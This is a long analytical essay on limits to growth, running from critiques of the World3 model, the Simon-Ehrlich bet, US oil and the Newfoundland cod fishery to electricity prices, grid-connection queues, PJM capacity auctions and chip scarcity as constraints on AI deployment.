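The most detailed early critique was *Models of Doom* (1973), by a University of Sussex group led by Sam Cole and Christopher Freeman. According to *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025), its two main claims were that the MIT team had chosen pessimistic values for its model and that small changes to a few of them could turn collapse into growth. The Sussex group also argued that enough technical and social progress could overcome natural limits or keep postponing them (*Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation*, 2025).

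This last argument depends on how technology enters the model. The MIT team had included better technology, but as single jumps, such as a cut in resource use per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level. The Sussex group thought improvement should continue year after year. The formula for a growing drain on a fixed stock shows why this matters. Suppose again that output grows by 4 percent a year and that there is a 250-year stock of resources:

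| Resource use per unit of output | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|
| Never changes | 60 years |
| Falls once, to a quarter | 93 years |
| Falls by 2 percent every year | 90 years |
| Falls by 4.4 percent every year | Forever |

In the last case, total use shrinks by 0.4 percent a year, and all future use adds up to 250 years' worth at the starting rate (1 divided by 0.004). Steady progress can therefore remove a limit if it is faster than growth, which no single improvement can do while growth continues. Progress of 2 percent a year does no better than the single improvement. New discoveries also help, because they add to the stock while efficiency slows its depletion.

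The MIT team had anticipated the appeal to technology. They argued that technology can relieve the symptoms of growth without removing the cause, and that each further gain costs more. At one sugar-beet plant, removing organic waste cost less than a dollar a pound for the first 30 percent, more than $20 a pound beyond 65 percent, and $60 at 95 percent. This illustrates rising costs well for a single method at a single plant, but over decades much progress comes from replacing one method with another, and the old method's cost curve doesn't show what the new one will cost.

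The team also anticipated the charge that their numbers were arbitrary. They argued that the loops in a model determine whether it grows, swings or collapses, and that the exact values affect only the timing. This is true for modest changes, but not when a change alters which of two competing rates is faster, as the step from 2 to 4.4 percent does in the table. The team conceded much of the disputed point in a later version of World3, which includes a scenario with exceptionally rapid technical progress. In that scenario, the rising cost of technology causes industrial output to decline, but nothing collapses.

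The two sides also disagreed about whether people would react to pollution in time. World3 combines all pollution, from pesticides to nuclear waste, in one global number. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) explains that the Sussex group objected that pollution is mostly local, and that people suffering from it would demand action long before the whole planet was in danger. The modelers answered that societies recognize slow problems late, and Hecox thought the critics had never explained why they ignored this lag. Both sides can point to later events. Rich countries greatly reduced smog and took the lead out of gasoline, as the Sussex group would have expected. But carbon dioxide, which is invisible and spreads its harm over the whole world and many decades, has kept accumulating.

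### Missing data and missing prices

In 1973, the Yale economist William Nordhaus published *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, a critique of World2, an earlier and simpler model by Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics. The MIT team had built World3 from World2, so much of the criticism applied to both. In a passage that appears in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), Nordhaus objected that Forrester had predicted, without reference to economic theory or data, that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990. Living standards have risen a great deal since 1990.

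Nordhaus made the case more plainly in an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*. He complained, among other things, that Forrester's model had population growing faster as people became richer, whereas almost every study had found the opposite. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the model, quotes Forrester's published reply in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Forrester said Nordhaus had taken a single equation, which gives the effect of income when food, crowding and pollution stay constant, and compared it with historical data in which all of them had changed. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose. Forrester was right about this, and the objection is even weaker against World3, which links higher income to smaller families.

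Nordhaus's complaint about prices has held up better. He pointed out that when resources run low in World2, nobody pays more for them, so nobody economizes, recycles or switches to another material. World3 does include rising costs, since companies need more capital to extract each ton. But in the standard run, the higher cost only takes money away from investment and gives nobody a reason to use less.

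Nordhaus's 1992 paper shows how much this omission matters. It starts with a simple growth model in which land is fixed, resources run down and technology stands still, and living standards decline just as they do in World3. Then it adds technical progress at a rate h and lets producers substitute labor and capital for land and resources. Output per person now grows as long as

h > (share of land and resources) × (population growth) + (share of resources) × (depletion rate)

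The shares measure how much each input contributes to output. If land and resources together have a share of 20 percent, resources alone have a share of 10 percent, population grows by 1 percent a year and depletion is 0.5 percent a year, the right side is 0.25 percent a year. Productivity in rich countries has historically grown by 1 to 2 percent a year, so progress easily exceeds the right side in this version.

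The threshold is so low because other inputs can easily replace resources, so a 10 percent drop in resources reduces output by only about 1 percent. Nordhaus also described "lethal conditions" under which the economy declines anyway. If production needs a minimum amount of some resource per unit of output, and technology does not lower that amount, output must eventually shrink as fast as the resource does. In that case, Nordhaus wrote, "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it."

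This position was fairer than the one Nordhaus took in the 1970s because it left the outcome to evidence about substitution and technical progress. It also showed how fragile long-range forecasts are. In the simple model, the economy decays if progress is slightly below the threshold and grows forever if it is slightly above. A forecaster with only rough estimates of the rate of progress and the threshold may get even the direction wrong.

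### Why a good fit proved little

Several researchers have compared World3's scenarios with what happened after 1972. Turner used data from 1970 to 2000 and found that the world had closely followed the standard run. Herrington published a similar comparison in 2021, using a newer version of the model (described in Herrington 2022). According to Guliyeva and colleagues, the data fit two other scenarios best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse from pollution, while the other assumes exceptionally rapid technical progress and has no collapse. The scenario in which society deliberately stabilizes itself fit worst.

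The two best matches end very differently, but their curves had hardly separated by 2020, so the data could not distinguish them. This is a general problem with forecasting limits. A quantity that follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and has reached 5 percent of its ceiling grows at 95 percent of its unrestrained rate. If the ceiling were twice as high, it would grow at 97.5 percent. Few social statistics are accurate enough to reveal such a small difference, yet the higher ceiling delays the turn by about one doubling time. In World3, about 95 percent of the resources of 1900 were still in the ground in 1970. The model's agreement with history over those seventy years therefore tested almost nothing about how an economy behaves when resources become scarce.

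The latest recalibration, which Nebel and colleagues published online in 2023, adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to match eight sets of data. The new curves lie between the standard run and the run with doubled resources, and depletion still causes a collapse. Nebel and colleagues wrote that the peaks were higher and came a few years later; Guliyeva and colleagues give the shift as fifty years, which appears to be a mistake. With 35 adjustable parameters and eight mostly smooth series, a good fit is easy to get, and many other combinations of values would probably fit about as well but could produce peaks at different times.

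Guliyeva and colleagues describe an earlier recalibration of the model, with data from 1995 to 2012, which found that services had grown faster than expected and that food production had risen with less damage to the soil. These departures from the model are adaptations of the kind the critics said were missing. Comparisons with historical data can count against a model whose curves diverge from history early on, but the growth they test was never in dispute.

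Guliyeva and colleagues have also added AI to the model, as a share of industrial output that produces carbon emissions and electronic waste. Compared with the standard run, long-lived pollution peaks 4 percent higher and is 45 percent higher in 2100. They present this as a demonstration that the method works, not as a forecast, and several of their inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. The exercise has little bearing on what might slow AI deployment, because AI in the model shrinks only when industry as a whole does.

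### Metals, oil and cod

The best-known attempt to settle the dispute was a bet. In 1980, the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted widespread famine and scarcity, to name any raw materials that would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him.

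The world gained more than 800 million people during those ten years, and the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990, Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07 because the basket had lost about 58 percent of its value. Some of the decline had causes economists would cite, such as aluminum and plastics replacing tin in packaging and optical fiber beginning to replace copper in telephone networks. Simon was also lucky that the bet began near the end of a commodity boom and that an international cartel that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985.

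In 2010, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Price changes over ten years mostly reflected the market's cycle. Prices can rise because demand temporarily exceeds what mines produce, so these results don't show that the metals were running out. Simon's view of the long run may well be right, but the bet was weak evidence for it.

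Forecasts of US oil production could be tested over a longer period. In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, drew a bell-shaped curve of oil production in the lower 48 states, with the area under it equal to all the oil that would ever be extracted. Production would peak around 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, or around 1970 if it was 200 billion. US production peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Few forecasts of a limit have looked as accurate. Hubbert had correctly predicted a downturn, which World3's defenders could not yet claim for their model.

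Then production rose again, as drilling companies learned to drill sideways through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure water, and the high oil prices of the 2000s made this profitable on a large scale. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert had correctly estimated how much oil the methods of the time could extract, but the limit came from those methods rather than from the amount of oil in the ground. The limit still lasted for decades, during which Americans imported oil and kept driving, so it restricted domestic production much more than oil use.

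The cod fishery off Newfoundland is a case where the limit was real and the warnings failed. People had fished there for centuries without exhausting the stock. Factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s, and the catch of northern cod reached about 800,000 tons in 1968, far more than the fish could replace. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast, excluded most foreign boats and expected the stock to recover.

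Canadian government scientists overestimated the number of cod off Newfoundland, partly because they relied on trawlers' catch per hour. The remaining cod gathered in dense schools that crews could still find with sonar, so the catch per hour stayed high while the population shrank. In 1989 scientists advised cutting the quota by about half, but the government, worried about jobs, made a much smaller cut. By 1992 the stock of spawning fish had fallen to about 1 percent of its earlier size, and the government closed the fishery, putting roughly 30,000 people out of work. It intended the closure to last two years, but the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024, with a small quota.

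Higher prices could not have saved the cod. A boat that left a fish in the sea had no claim on it the following year, so a higher price only increased the incentive to catch the fish now. People who ate cod could buy pollock instead, and many fishing companies in Newfoundland later made good money from crab and shrimp. The limit ended the cod fishery for a generation but barely affected the world's supply of fish, so, as with American oil, whether it mattered depended on what one measured.

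### A checklist for limits

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any proposed limit:

- **Price:** Do the people who are using up the resource pay more as it becomes scarce?
- **Substitute:** Can they switch to something else, and how long would that take?
- **Owner:** Does anyone have both the power to restrict use and a reason to do so?
- **Delay:** Does the damage appear long before anyone responds to it?
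- **Threshold:** Is there a point beyond which recovery is slow or impossible?

| Case | Price | Substitute | Owner | Long delay | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five metals, 1980–1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few years, to open mines | No |
| US oil after 1970 | Yes | Imports, later shale | Yes | Decades, until shale | No |
| Northern cod | Not for fish left in the sea | For diners | In law, but ineffective | Years | Yes |
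| World3's standard run | Higher costs, but no switching | No | Not in the model | Decades | Yes |

A limit on a resource with a price, a substitute and an owner usually raises costs for a time, which can be nearly forty years, before it is overcome. A limit with a long delay and a threshold is much more dangerous, especially if nobody owns the resource. Whether a limit has these features depends on the place and the period; shale, for example, was not a substitute in 1975. These criteria apply to physical limits, so they would not have predicted how public alarm affected nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

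The checklist can be tried on an existing forecast about physical limits to AI. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how long energy use can keep growing before it reaches physical limits. Their basic formula is t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the limit and present use, with small adjustments in some cases. The nearest catastrophe they consider is waste heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and enough of it from fusion or fossil fuels would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. For this limit k is about 10, which puts it 333 years away at 3 percent annual growth and 67 years away at 15 percent, the rate they attribute to AI.

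Nachtrieb and Smith's arithmetic is correct, but they apply AI's 15 percent growth to the whole world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, instead of to AI's own use. By their own figures, AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 1.6 exajoules. Even that is roughly the share of all data centers, including the many that do not run AI. Growing at 15 percent a year, AI would need about 40 years to reach the world's present energy use, and the 67 years would begin only then.

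The checklist omits how far away a limit is, which makes waste heat look more alarming than it should. Nobody owns the planet's capacity to shed heat or charges for using it, the capacity has no substitute, and boiling is a threshold. But that limit is about 22,000 times the world's present energy use. Ten years of growth at 15 percent a year would roughly quadruple AI's energy use, to about 1 percent of the world's present total. That is about two doublings, and AI would need about 23 to reach the limit. Cod fishing, by contrast, had passed its limit before anyone tried to restrain it.

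Over such a long period, the growth rate matters far more than the limit. Doubling the heat the Earth can shed would delay the date by less than five years, while slowing growth from 15 to 3 percent a year would delay it by more than 250 years. Yet Nachtrieb and Smith do not try to explain the growth rate. They mention that expensive electricity, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data might slow AI, but in their simulation demand grows at a constant rate. The same omission ruined earlier forecasts of computing's electricity use. Their result establishes that 15 percent growth cannot continue for centuries, but the cost of electricity and the time it takes to connect a data center to the grid are far more relevant to the next ten years.

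## Electricity prices and grid connections

People often mix up three feedbacks when they discuss AI's "power problem". First, the price AI companies pay for electricity rises as they use more of it. Second, they have to wait for grid connections, and the wait gets longer as more of them apply. Third, their demand may raise everyone else's bills, which costs the companies nothing directly but gives voters a reason to act against them. A company can escape one of these pressures by making another worse. For example, if it outbids other customers for scarce power, its own growth hardly slows, but their bills go up, which gives voters more reason to act.

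### What power costs an AI company

A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) gives the average US residential rate as $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the yearly bill would be $1.4 billion. Large industrial customers usually pay about half as much, so $0.7 billion is more realistic.

The buildings and chips cost far more than electricity. OpenAI and its partners are building a campus in Abilene, Texas, that will draw 1.2 gigawatts and cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, a plausible working life for the chips, that is $6.7 billion per gigawatt each year before interest. Electricity is then about a tenth of the yearly cost, so doubling its price would raise the total by about a tenth.

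This makes AI's demand for electricity very inelastic. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that customers buy 0.6 percent less computing when its price rises by 1 percent. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of computing, a 1 percent rise in the price of electricity reduces AI's use of it by only about 0.06 percent.

Loop strength also depends on how easily AI can get more power. Either generators produce more or other customers use less. If AI uses a share a of all electricity, e is the elasticity of total supply and u is the elasticity of other customers' demand, the supply elasticity that AI faces is

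s = (e + (1 − a)·u)/a

*Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) puts data centers of all kinds at 4.4 percent of US electricity demand, so a is roughly 5 percent. Suppose that e is 0.1, because power plants take years to build, and that u is 0.2. Then s is 5.8, and G is 0.06 divided by 5.8, or about 0.01.

With these values, a doubling of AI's demand raises the price of electricity by 12 to 13 percent and reduces AI's growth by about 1 percent. The formula treats s as constant, but s falls as AI's share grows. With that included, the price rises by about 19 percent and AI's growth is reduced by about 1.5 percent. Other customers use 3 percent less electricity, but their bills still rise by 15 percent, while an AI company's total costs rise by only about 2 percent. About two thirds of AI's extra power comes from other customers using less.

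The elasticities are illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Even if AI used half of a region's electricity, G would be only 0.15, and 87 percent of the growth would remain. Expensive electricity could seriously restrain AI only through the political response of the people who share the grid with it.

### Why connecting takes years

Being willing to pay more for electricity does not help a company that cannot get a grid connection. Before a new power plant or large customer connects, the grid operator simulates how it would change the flow of power at peak demand, identifies the lines and substations that need upgrading, and quotes a price. The developer then decides whether to go ahead. According to Works in Progress, the median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centers have a separate queue with similar problems. *The Electricity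 Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they wait up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market.

The queue also has a reinforcing loop. A place in it costs little and operators serve applicants in order, so developers apply early, and often at several locations for the same project. The longer the wait, the more speculative requests they file, which makes the wait longer. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests they made since 2000. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies of the projects behind it, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. One such revision tripled a wind farm's upgrade costs after the farm had started operating.

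Grid connection queues are a poor guide to future electricity demand. By October 2025, data centers had requested 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, where record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. A former Google executive quoted by RTO Insider thought there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers being built.

Equipment is scarce too. When CSIS published its analysis, gas turbine manufacturers had orders stretching past 2028, and a project that ordered a turbine then was unlikely to produce power before 2030. Large transformers, which lower the voltage from transmission lines to a level the site can use, also take years to arrive.

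The main way around the queue is to generate power on site. When xAI's data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Such turbines cost much more to run than a large power plant, but waiting for a grid connection can cost more. If on-site power costs twice as much, a one-gigawatt site's power bill rises by $0.7 billion a year, whereas leaving a finished site idle for a year wastes $6.7 billion of capital. Works in Progress reports that 62 percent of data centers are considering some form of off-grid power.

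On-site generation has limits as an adaptation. It gets harder as more companies try it, because they join the same backlog for turbines as the utilities. It also creates new grievances. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026, Epoch AI) describes how nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines.

Data centers could also connect sooner if they agreed to use less power at peak times. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of the system is idle otherwise. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could accommodate 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers cut their yearly use by 0.25 percent at peak times, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours. The 76 gigawatts is close to what US data centers might need in 2030. Ostrovsky points out that data centers would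 already be doing this if it were easy. Data centers can move some work to another region for an hour, but a federal energy advisory board quoted in eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* concluded that flexibility does not remove the need for power that is always available.

### PJM's capacity auctions

The best-documented shortage is on the grid that PJM runs for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year, and pays some customers to promise to cut their use. The auction price is supposed to show when the region needs more plants.

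PJM's capacity price for the year starting June 2024 was $28.92 per megawatt per day, according to EUCI's *Facing economic capacity and regulatory pressures PJM offers new policies*. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion in that auction to $14.7 billion in the next. State governors objected, and PJM agreed with them and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on a price cap and floor.

Prices have hit the cap ever since. In December 2025, PJM bought capacity for 2027–28 at $333.44 and ended up 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, the first time the whole region had fallen short. In July 2026, the auction for 2028–29 cleared at the new cap of $325, and the shortfall grew to 6,831 megawatts (PJM 2026). PJM still expects to have 14.7 percent more capacity than peak demand, compared with a target of about 20 percent, so the shortfall does not make blackouts certain.

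These prices attracted very little new supply. New plants and upgrades to old ones added 774 megawatts in December and only 525 in July, according to Utility Dive. Customers' promises to cut their use at peak times fell by 277 megawatts, although the price was more than eleven times its level four delivery years earlier.

The cap is part of the reason. Without it, the July price would have been nearly $555, and an analyst at Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable. Once the price reaches the cap, further growth in demand cannot raise it, so developers have no added incentive to build. Supply then falls short of demand, and officials have to decide who goes without. The analyst warned of an "intervention doom loop," in which each measure to hold prices down makes another necessary.

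There is a reasonable case for the cap, though. Without it the auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, and most of the difference would have gone to existing plants. PJM used to hold its auctions three years ahead, but after delays the July auction came less than two years before the plants have to be ready. Few developers could have built anything in that time, whatever the price. Independent power producers say they have proposed tens of gigawatts of projects since prices jumped in 2024 but cannot get permits and connections quickly enough. The cap may do more harm later, if developers come to expect governors to step in whenever prices are high.

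Capacity prices have little effect on AI companies. Capacity for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $119 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day and would cost about $203 million at $555, which is 2 to 3 percent of the site's yearly capital cost.

PJM then tried to make large customers pay for the plants they need. It proposed a "backstop," a one-time purchase of new capacity on contracts of up to 15 years, with the cost charged to the growth in large loads such as data centers. Its board chose a compulsory scheme because it doubted that a voluntary one would secure enough capacity (PJM, 2026). Bidding was due to start on September 30, 2026. The day before, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, largely over how to divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October, PJM filed an amended plan that moved the start of bidding to March 1,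 2027 (PJM, 2026). Under that plan, PJM would pay an average of up to $555, the price that the cap had prevented in July.

By then much of the shortfall seemed to be disappearing. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities had cut their forecasts of demand from large customers, and that analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, thought the backstop might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800. Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* had predicted something like this. Once a forecast commits somebody to pay for capacity, utilities and data centers have a reason to forecast more cautiously.

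Some of the missing demand may only be delayed. When PJM lowered an earlier forecast, the Jefferies analysts attributed the cut to delays rather than weaker demand. Either way, a shortfall against a forecast is weak evidence that a lack of power has stopped a corresponding number of data centers.

The forecast is now the main point of dispute. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. Advocates from five states took the request to FERC on November 27, arguing that customers would be paying for data centers that may never exist. PJM kept the auction scheduled for December 9 to 15, with a cap of $337.83 (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*).

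### How much data centers add to household bills

A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills. Much of a bill covers poles, wires and substations, which cost about the same however much power flows through them. If the grid has spare capacity, a big new customer shares those fixed costs and everyone else can pay less. But everyone usually pays more if the utility has to build new lines or buy scarce capacity.

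Until recently, the first effect seems to have been at least as strong in most places. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that states where demand grew faster tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use an especially large share of the power, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This correlation may arise partly because developers look for states with cheap power and room on the grid. Most of those years also came before the high prices from capacity auctions reached customers' bills.

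The evidence from PJM points in the opposite direction. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports an estimate by PJM's market monitor that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the cost of the July 2026 auction and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. Averaged over those four auctions, data centers' share is roughly $110 a year for each person PJM serves. Households pay only part of this, because businesses, including the data centers themselves, also pay a share, and utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts avoid part of the auction price.

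Data centers have also affected the wholesale price of electricity. Wholesale prices in PJM's region were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the monitor attributed at most a quarter of that increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centers. Wholesale costs are only part of a household's bill.

Some observers blame PJM's forecasts more than the data centers. Texas has also attracted many data centers, but its prices, which depend less on forecasts, rose about as much as the national average. The queue for grid connections also adds to the cost. Works in Progress reports that the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63 percent less if 30 percent of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more had been connected.

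The illustrative calculation, with its supply elasticity of 0.1, therefore fits a region that has run out of spare capacity better than the whole country. But politicians can react to high bills before economists agree. Governors forced a price cap on PJM within months of the first expensive auction, so the reaction changed the power market well before it had much effect on data centers. Votes and moratoriums aimed at data centers are a separate, slower response.

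### Does power bind?

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Its best evidence was that the large cloud companies had chips they did not yet have the power to run. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have also described energy as a limit on what they can build.

CSIS also explained how the US could be short of power after adding 172 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2010. Much of that was wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. PJM counts nuclear at 95 percent of its rated capacity, coal at 84 percent, onshore wind at 34 percent and solar at 13 percent. On that basis, US capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. CSIS acknowledged that applying PJM's percentages to the whole country is rough. Doing so probably undervalues solar in places like Texas, where batteries now store some of the midday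 surplus for the evening.

A December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter took the other side. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes it as explaining "why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky gives much of the reasoning, starting with the point that power is cheap next to chips, so companies that can afford the chips will pay whatever it takes to run them. They can install gas turbines quickly, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Solar power, batteries and flexible operation can add more capacity. American power generation stopped growing for decades because demand did, and Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably grow again now that there are customers for it. CSIS itself mentions a precedent, the more than 220 gigawatts of gas plants that the industry built between 2001 and 2005.

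OpenAI funded the CSIS analysis, and AI companies that want faster permits have an interest in describing the power shortage as severe. Grid operators, whose job is to prevent blackouts, have more to lose from too little capacity than from too much. Epoch AI shows that companies would pay for power but is less convincing about how soon they could get it.

Events since 2025 fit Epoch AI's view better, at least for the country as a whole. Installed computing capacity worldwide grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A severe national power shortage would have made this growth very difficult, but a mild one would not have. If a lack of power kept 10 percent of chips idle and capacity otherwise doubled every nine months, deployment would be delayed by only about six weeks.

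Within the country, power has a much larger effect on where companies build. CSIS expected data-center capacity to more than double in 29 states. Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost none, attracted projects of several gigawatts. Companies can train models almost anywhere, so that work goes wherever power is available soonest. Services that need a fast response are harder to move, which is why Virginia keeps growing despite long waits for grid connections. Overall, connection limits currently seem to relocate and briefly delay AI deployment more than they cap it. That judgment should change if cloud companies start postponing chip deliveries for several quarters because they have nowhere to plug the chips in.

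Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the current trend continues. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. Training a single leading model could take 10 gigawatts, more than the largest US power plant can produce, although companies could divide the work among several sites.

### Could efficiency rescue the grid again?

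Similarly alarming forecasts have been wrong before. In a 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that computing would use half of America's electricity within a decade. They put the internet's current share at about 8 percent, roughly eight times what researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then found. They also assumed that electricity use would grow with the number of machines and the traffic between them. Instead, flat screens and laptops replaced monitors and desktops that used more power, and data centers became more efficient.

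Mills now directs the National Center for Energy Analytics, whose report *The Rise of AI* forecasts that AI will require 75 to 100 gigawatts of new generation by 2030. This time, others have published similar figures. CSIS cited more than 80 gigawatts of data centers that could open by 2030, and Anthropic expected the US AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. These forecasts rely on similar trends and announcements, so their agreement doesn't prove them right, and Koomey and Masanet's *Understanding AI Energy Use* warns that many assessments of AI's effects lack rigor. But the starting point is sounder than it was in 1999, because the chips and buildings already exist and can be counted.

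Efficiency would also have to improve much faster than it did then. Many of the earlier savings came from removing waste that could be removed only once, such as servers that sat idle most of the day. AI data centers already keep their expensive chips busy. The chips account for about 40 percent of a site's power, according to Epoch AI, and the rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment. Even if engineers could eliminate all other power use, the same power would support only 2.5 times as many chips. With power demand doubling every year, growth would use up that gain in about 16 months.

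Chips are becoming roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, but computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, so electricity use is growing almost 1.9-fold a year (2.6 divided by 1.4). For efficiency alone to hold electricity use steady, it would have to improve by 160 percent a year, four times the current rate.

Greater efficiency also encourages people to use more computing, which economists call the rebound effect. How large it is depends on what gets cheaper. Suppose a new cooling system halves the electricity needed for each computation. Electricity is only a tenth of the cost, so computing becomes 5 percent cheaper, customers buy about 3 percent more of it, and nearly all of the saving survives. A better chip or algorithm that halves the whole cost of a computation, along with its electricity, has a much bigger rebound. If the elasticity of demand for computing is d, total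 electricity use changes by a factor of

½ × 2^d

If d is 0.6, electricity use falls by 24 percent instead of 50 percent. If d is 1, it stays the same, and if d is 1.5, it rises by 41 percent.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need only a small fraction of the usual chips and energy. Kleinman Center's *Load growth irrational exuberance crashes into DeepSeek* concluded that this had demolished the case for a rapid expansion of gas power, though it acknowledged that cheaper AI would probably increase power use in the long run. The release did not produce the lull in demand that some people expected, and AI's electricity use has kept climbing. One release cannot establish the value of d, however, because models were also getting better, which attracted customers too.

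Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, apply the same idea to the energy that AI might save elsewhere, for example by running buildings and power grids better. They expect that, without climate policies to prevent it, rebound effects will erode or even reverse the cuts in emissions. People may use more of whatever has become cheaper to run (direct rebound) or spend the savings on something else that uses energy (indirect rebound). AI's own emissions are also growing now, while the cuts would come later. Sterman and Turliuk call the difference a carbon "debt," and the warming it causes would persist even if later cuts offset those emissions.

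A large rebound means that efficiency works as an adaptation, letting AI deployment grow within the same power supply. If a company with a one-gigawatt connection and a long list of customers installs chips that are 40 percent more efficient, it will do 40 percent more computing with the same gigawatt, and its neighbors' electricity bills will stay the same.

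## Competition for chips and capital

A company that has secured enough electricity still faces the conflict Leicht described, in which serving popular models leaves fewer chips for research. Each expansion also costs more and takes longer to build than the last, so investors may want to see results before they pay for the next one. Both pressures come from AI's own growth. Competition for chips mainly slows research, and therefore capability, while cautious investors slow the growth of computing capacity.

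### How serving users squeezes research

Suppose a company uses a share s of its chips to serve users. Over a year its total computing power grows by a factor c, and the computing power its users need grows by a factor m. The computing power left for research then grows by a factor of

(c − s·m)/(1 − s)

If users initially take half the chips and total capacity quadruples, the capacity left for research grows by a factor of 8 − m, where m is the factor by which users' needs grow. Research capacity quadruples if users' needs also quadruple, doubles if they grow sixfold, and falls to zero if they grow eightfold.

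Use is growing faster than that. Sevilla reports that the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) has been rising about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size rises 3.4-fold. The comparison overstates the shortage, because companies met this demand, presumably by using smaller, more efficient models and some spare capacity. The company in the example could serve ten times as many tokens and keep half its chips for research if each token took 60 percent less computing. Companies also ration use, as Anthropic has done by cutting users' quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to work at other times.

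Few figures exist on how companies divide their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, put 58 percent of its spending in the first half of 2025 into computing for research. Computing of all kinds made up at most 70 percent of spending, so research took more than four fifths of the computing budget. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google gives about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, whose customers include companies that pay to use its Gemini models. Its research lab, DeepMind, shares the rest with services such as recommendations. Meta split its chips about evenly between advanced AI and recommendations in mid-2025.

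None of these figures tracks a company's research share over time, so outsiders can't tell how far that share has shrunk. METR found that research at Anthropic was speeding up in October 2026, which suggests that at least one company protected its research while its sales rose sharply.

### What scarce chips cost

Rental prices are better evidence of scarcity. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, had risen about 30 percent that year. Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius, a cloud provider, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October.

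If the elasticity of demand is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, a 30 percent price increase leads customers to buy about 15 percent less computing. With capacity doubling every nine months, that delays deployment by about two months. The delay is about three months after accounting for the fact that chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive.

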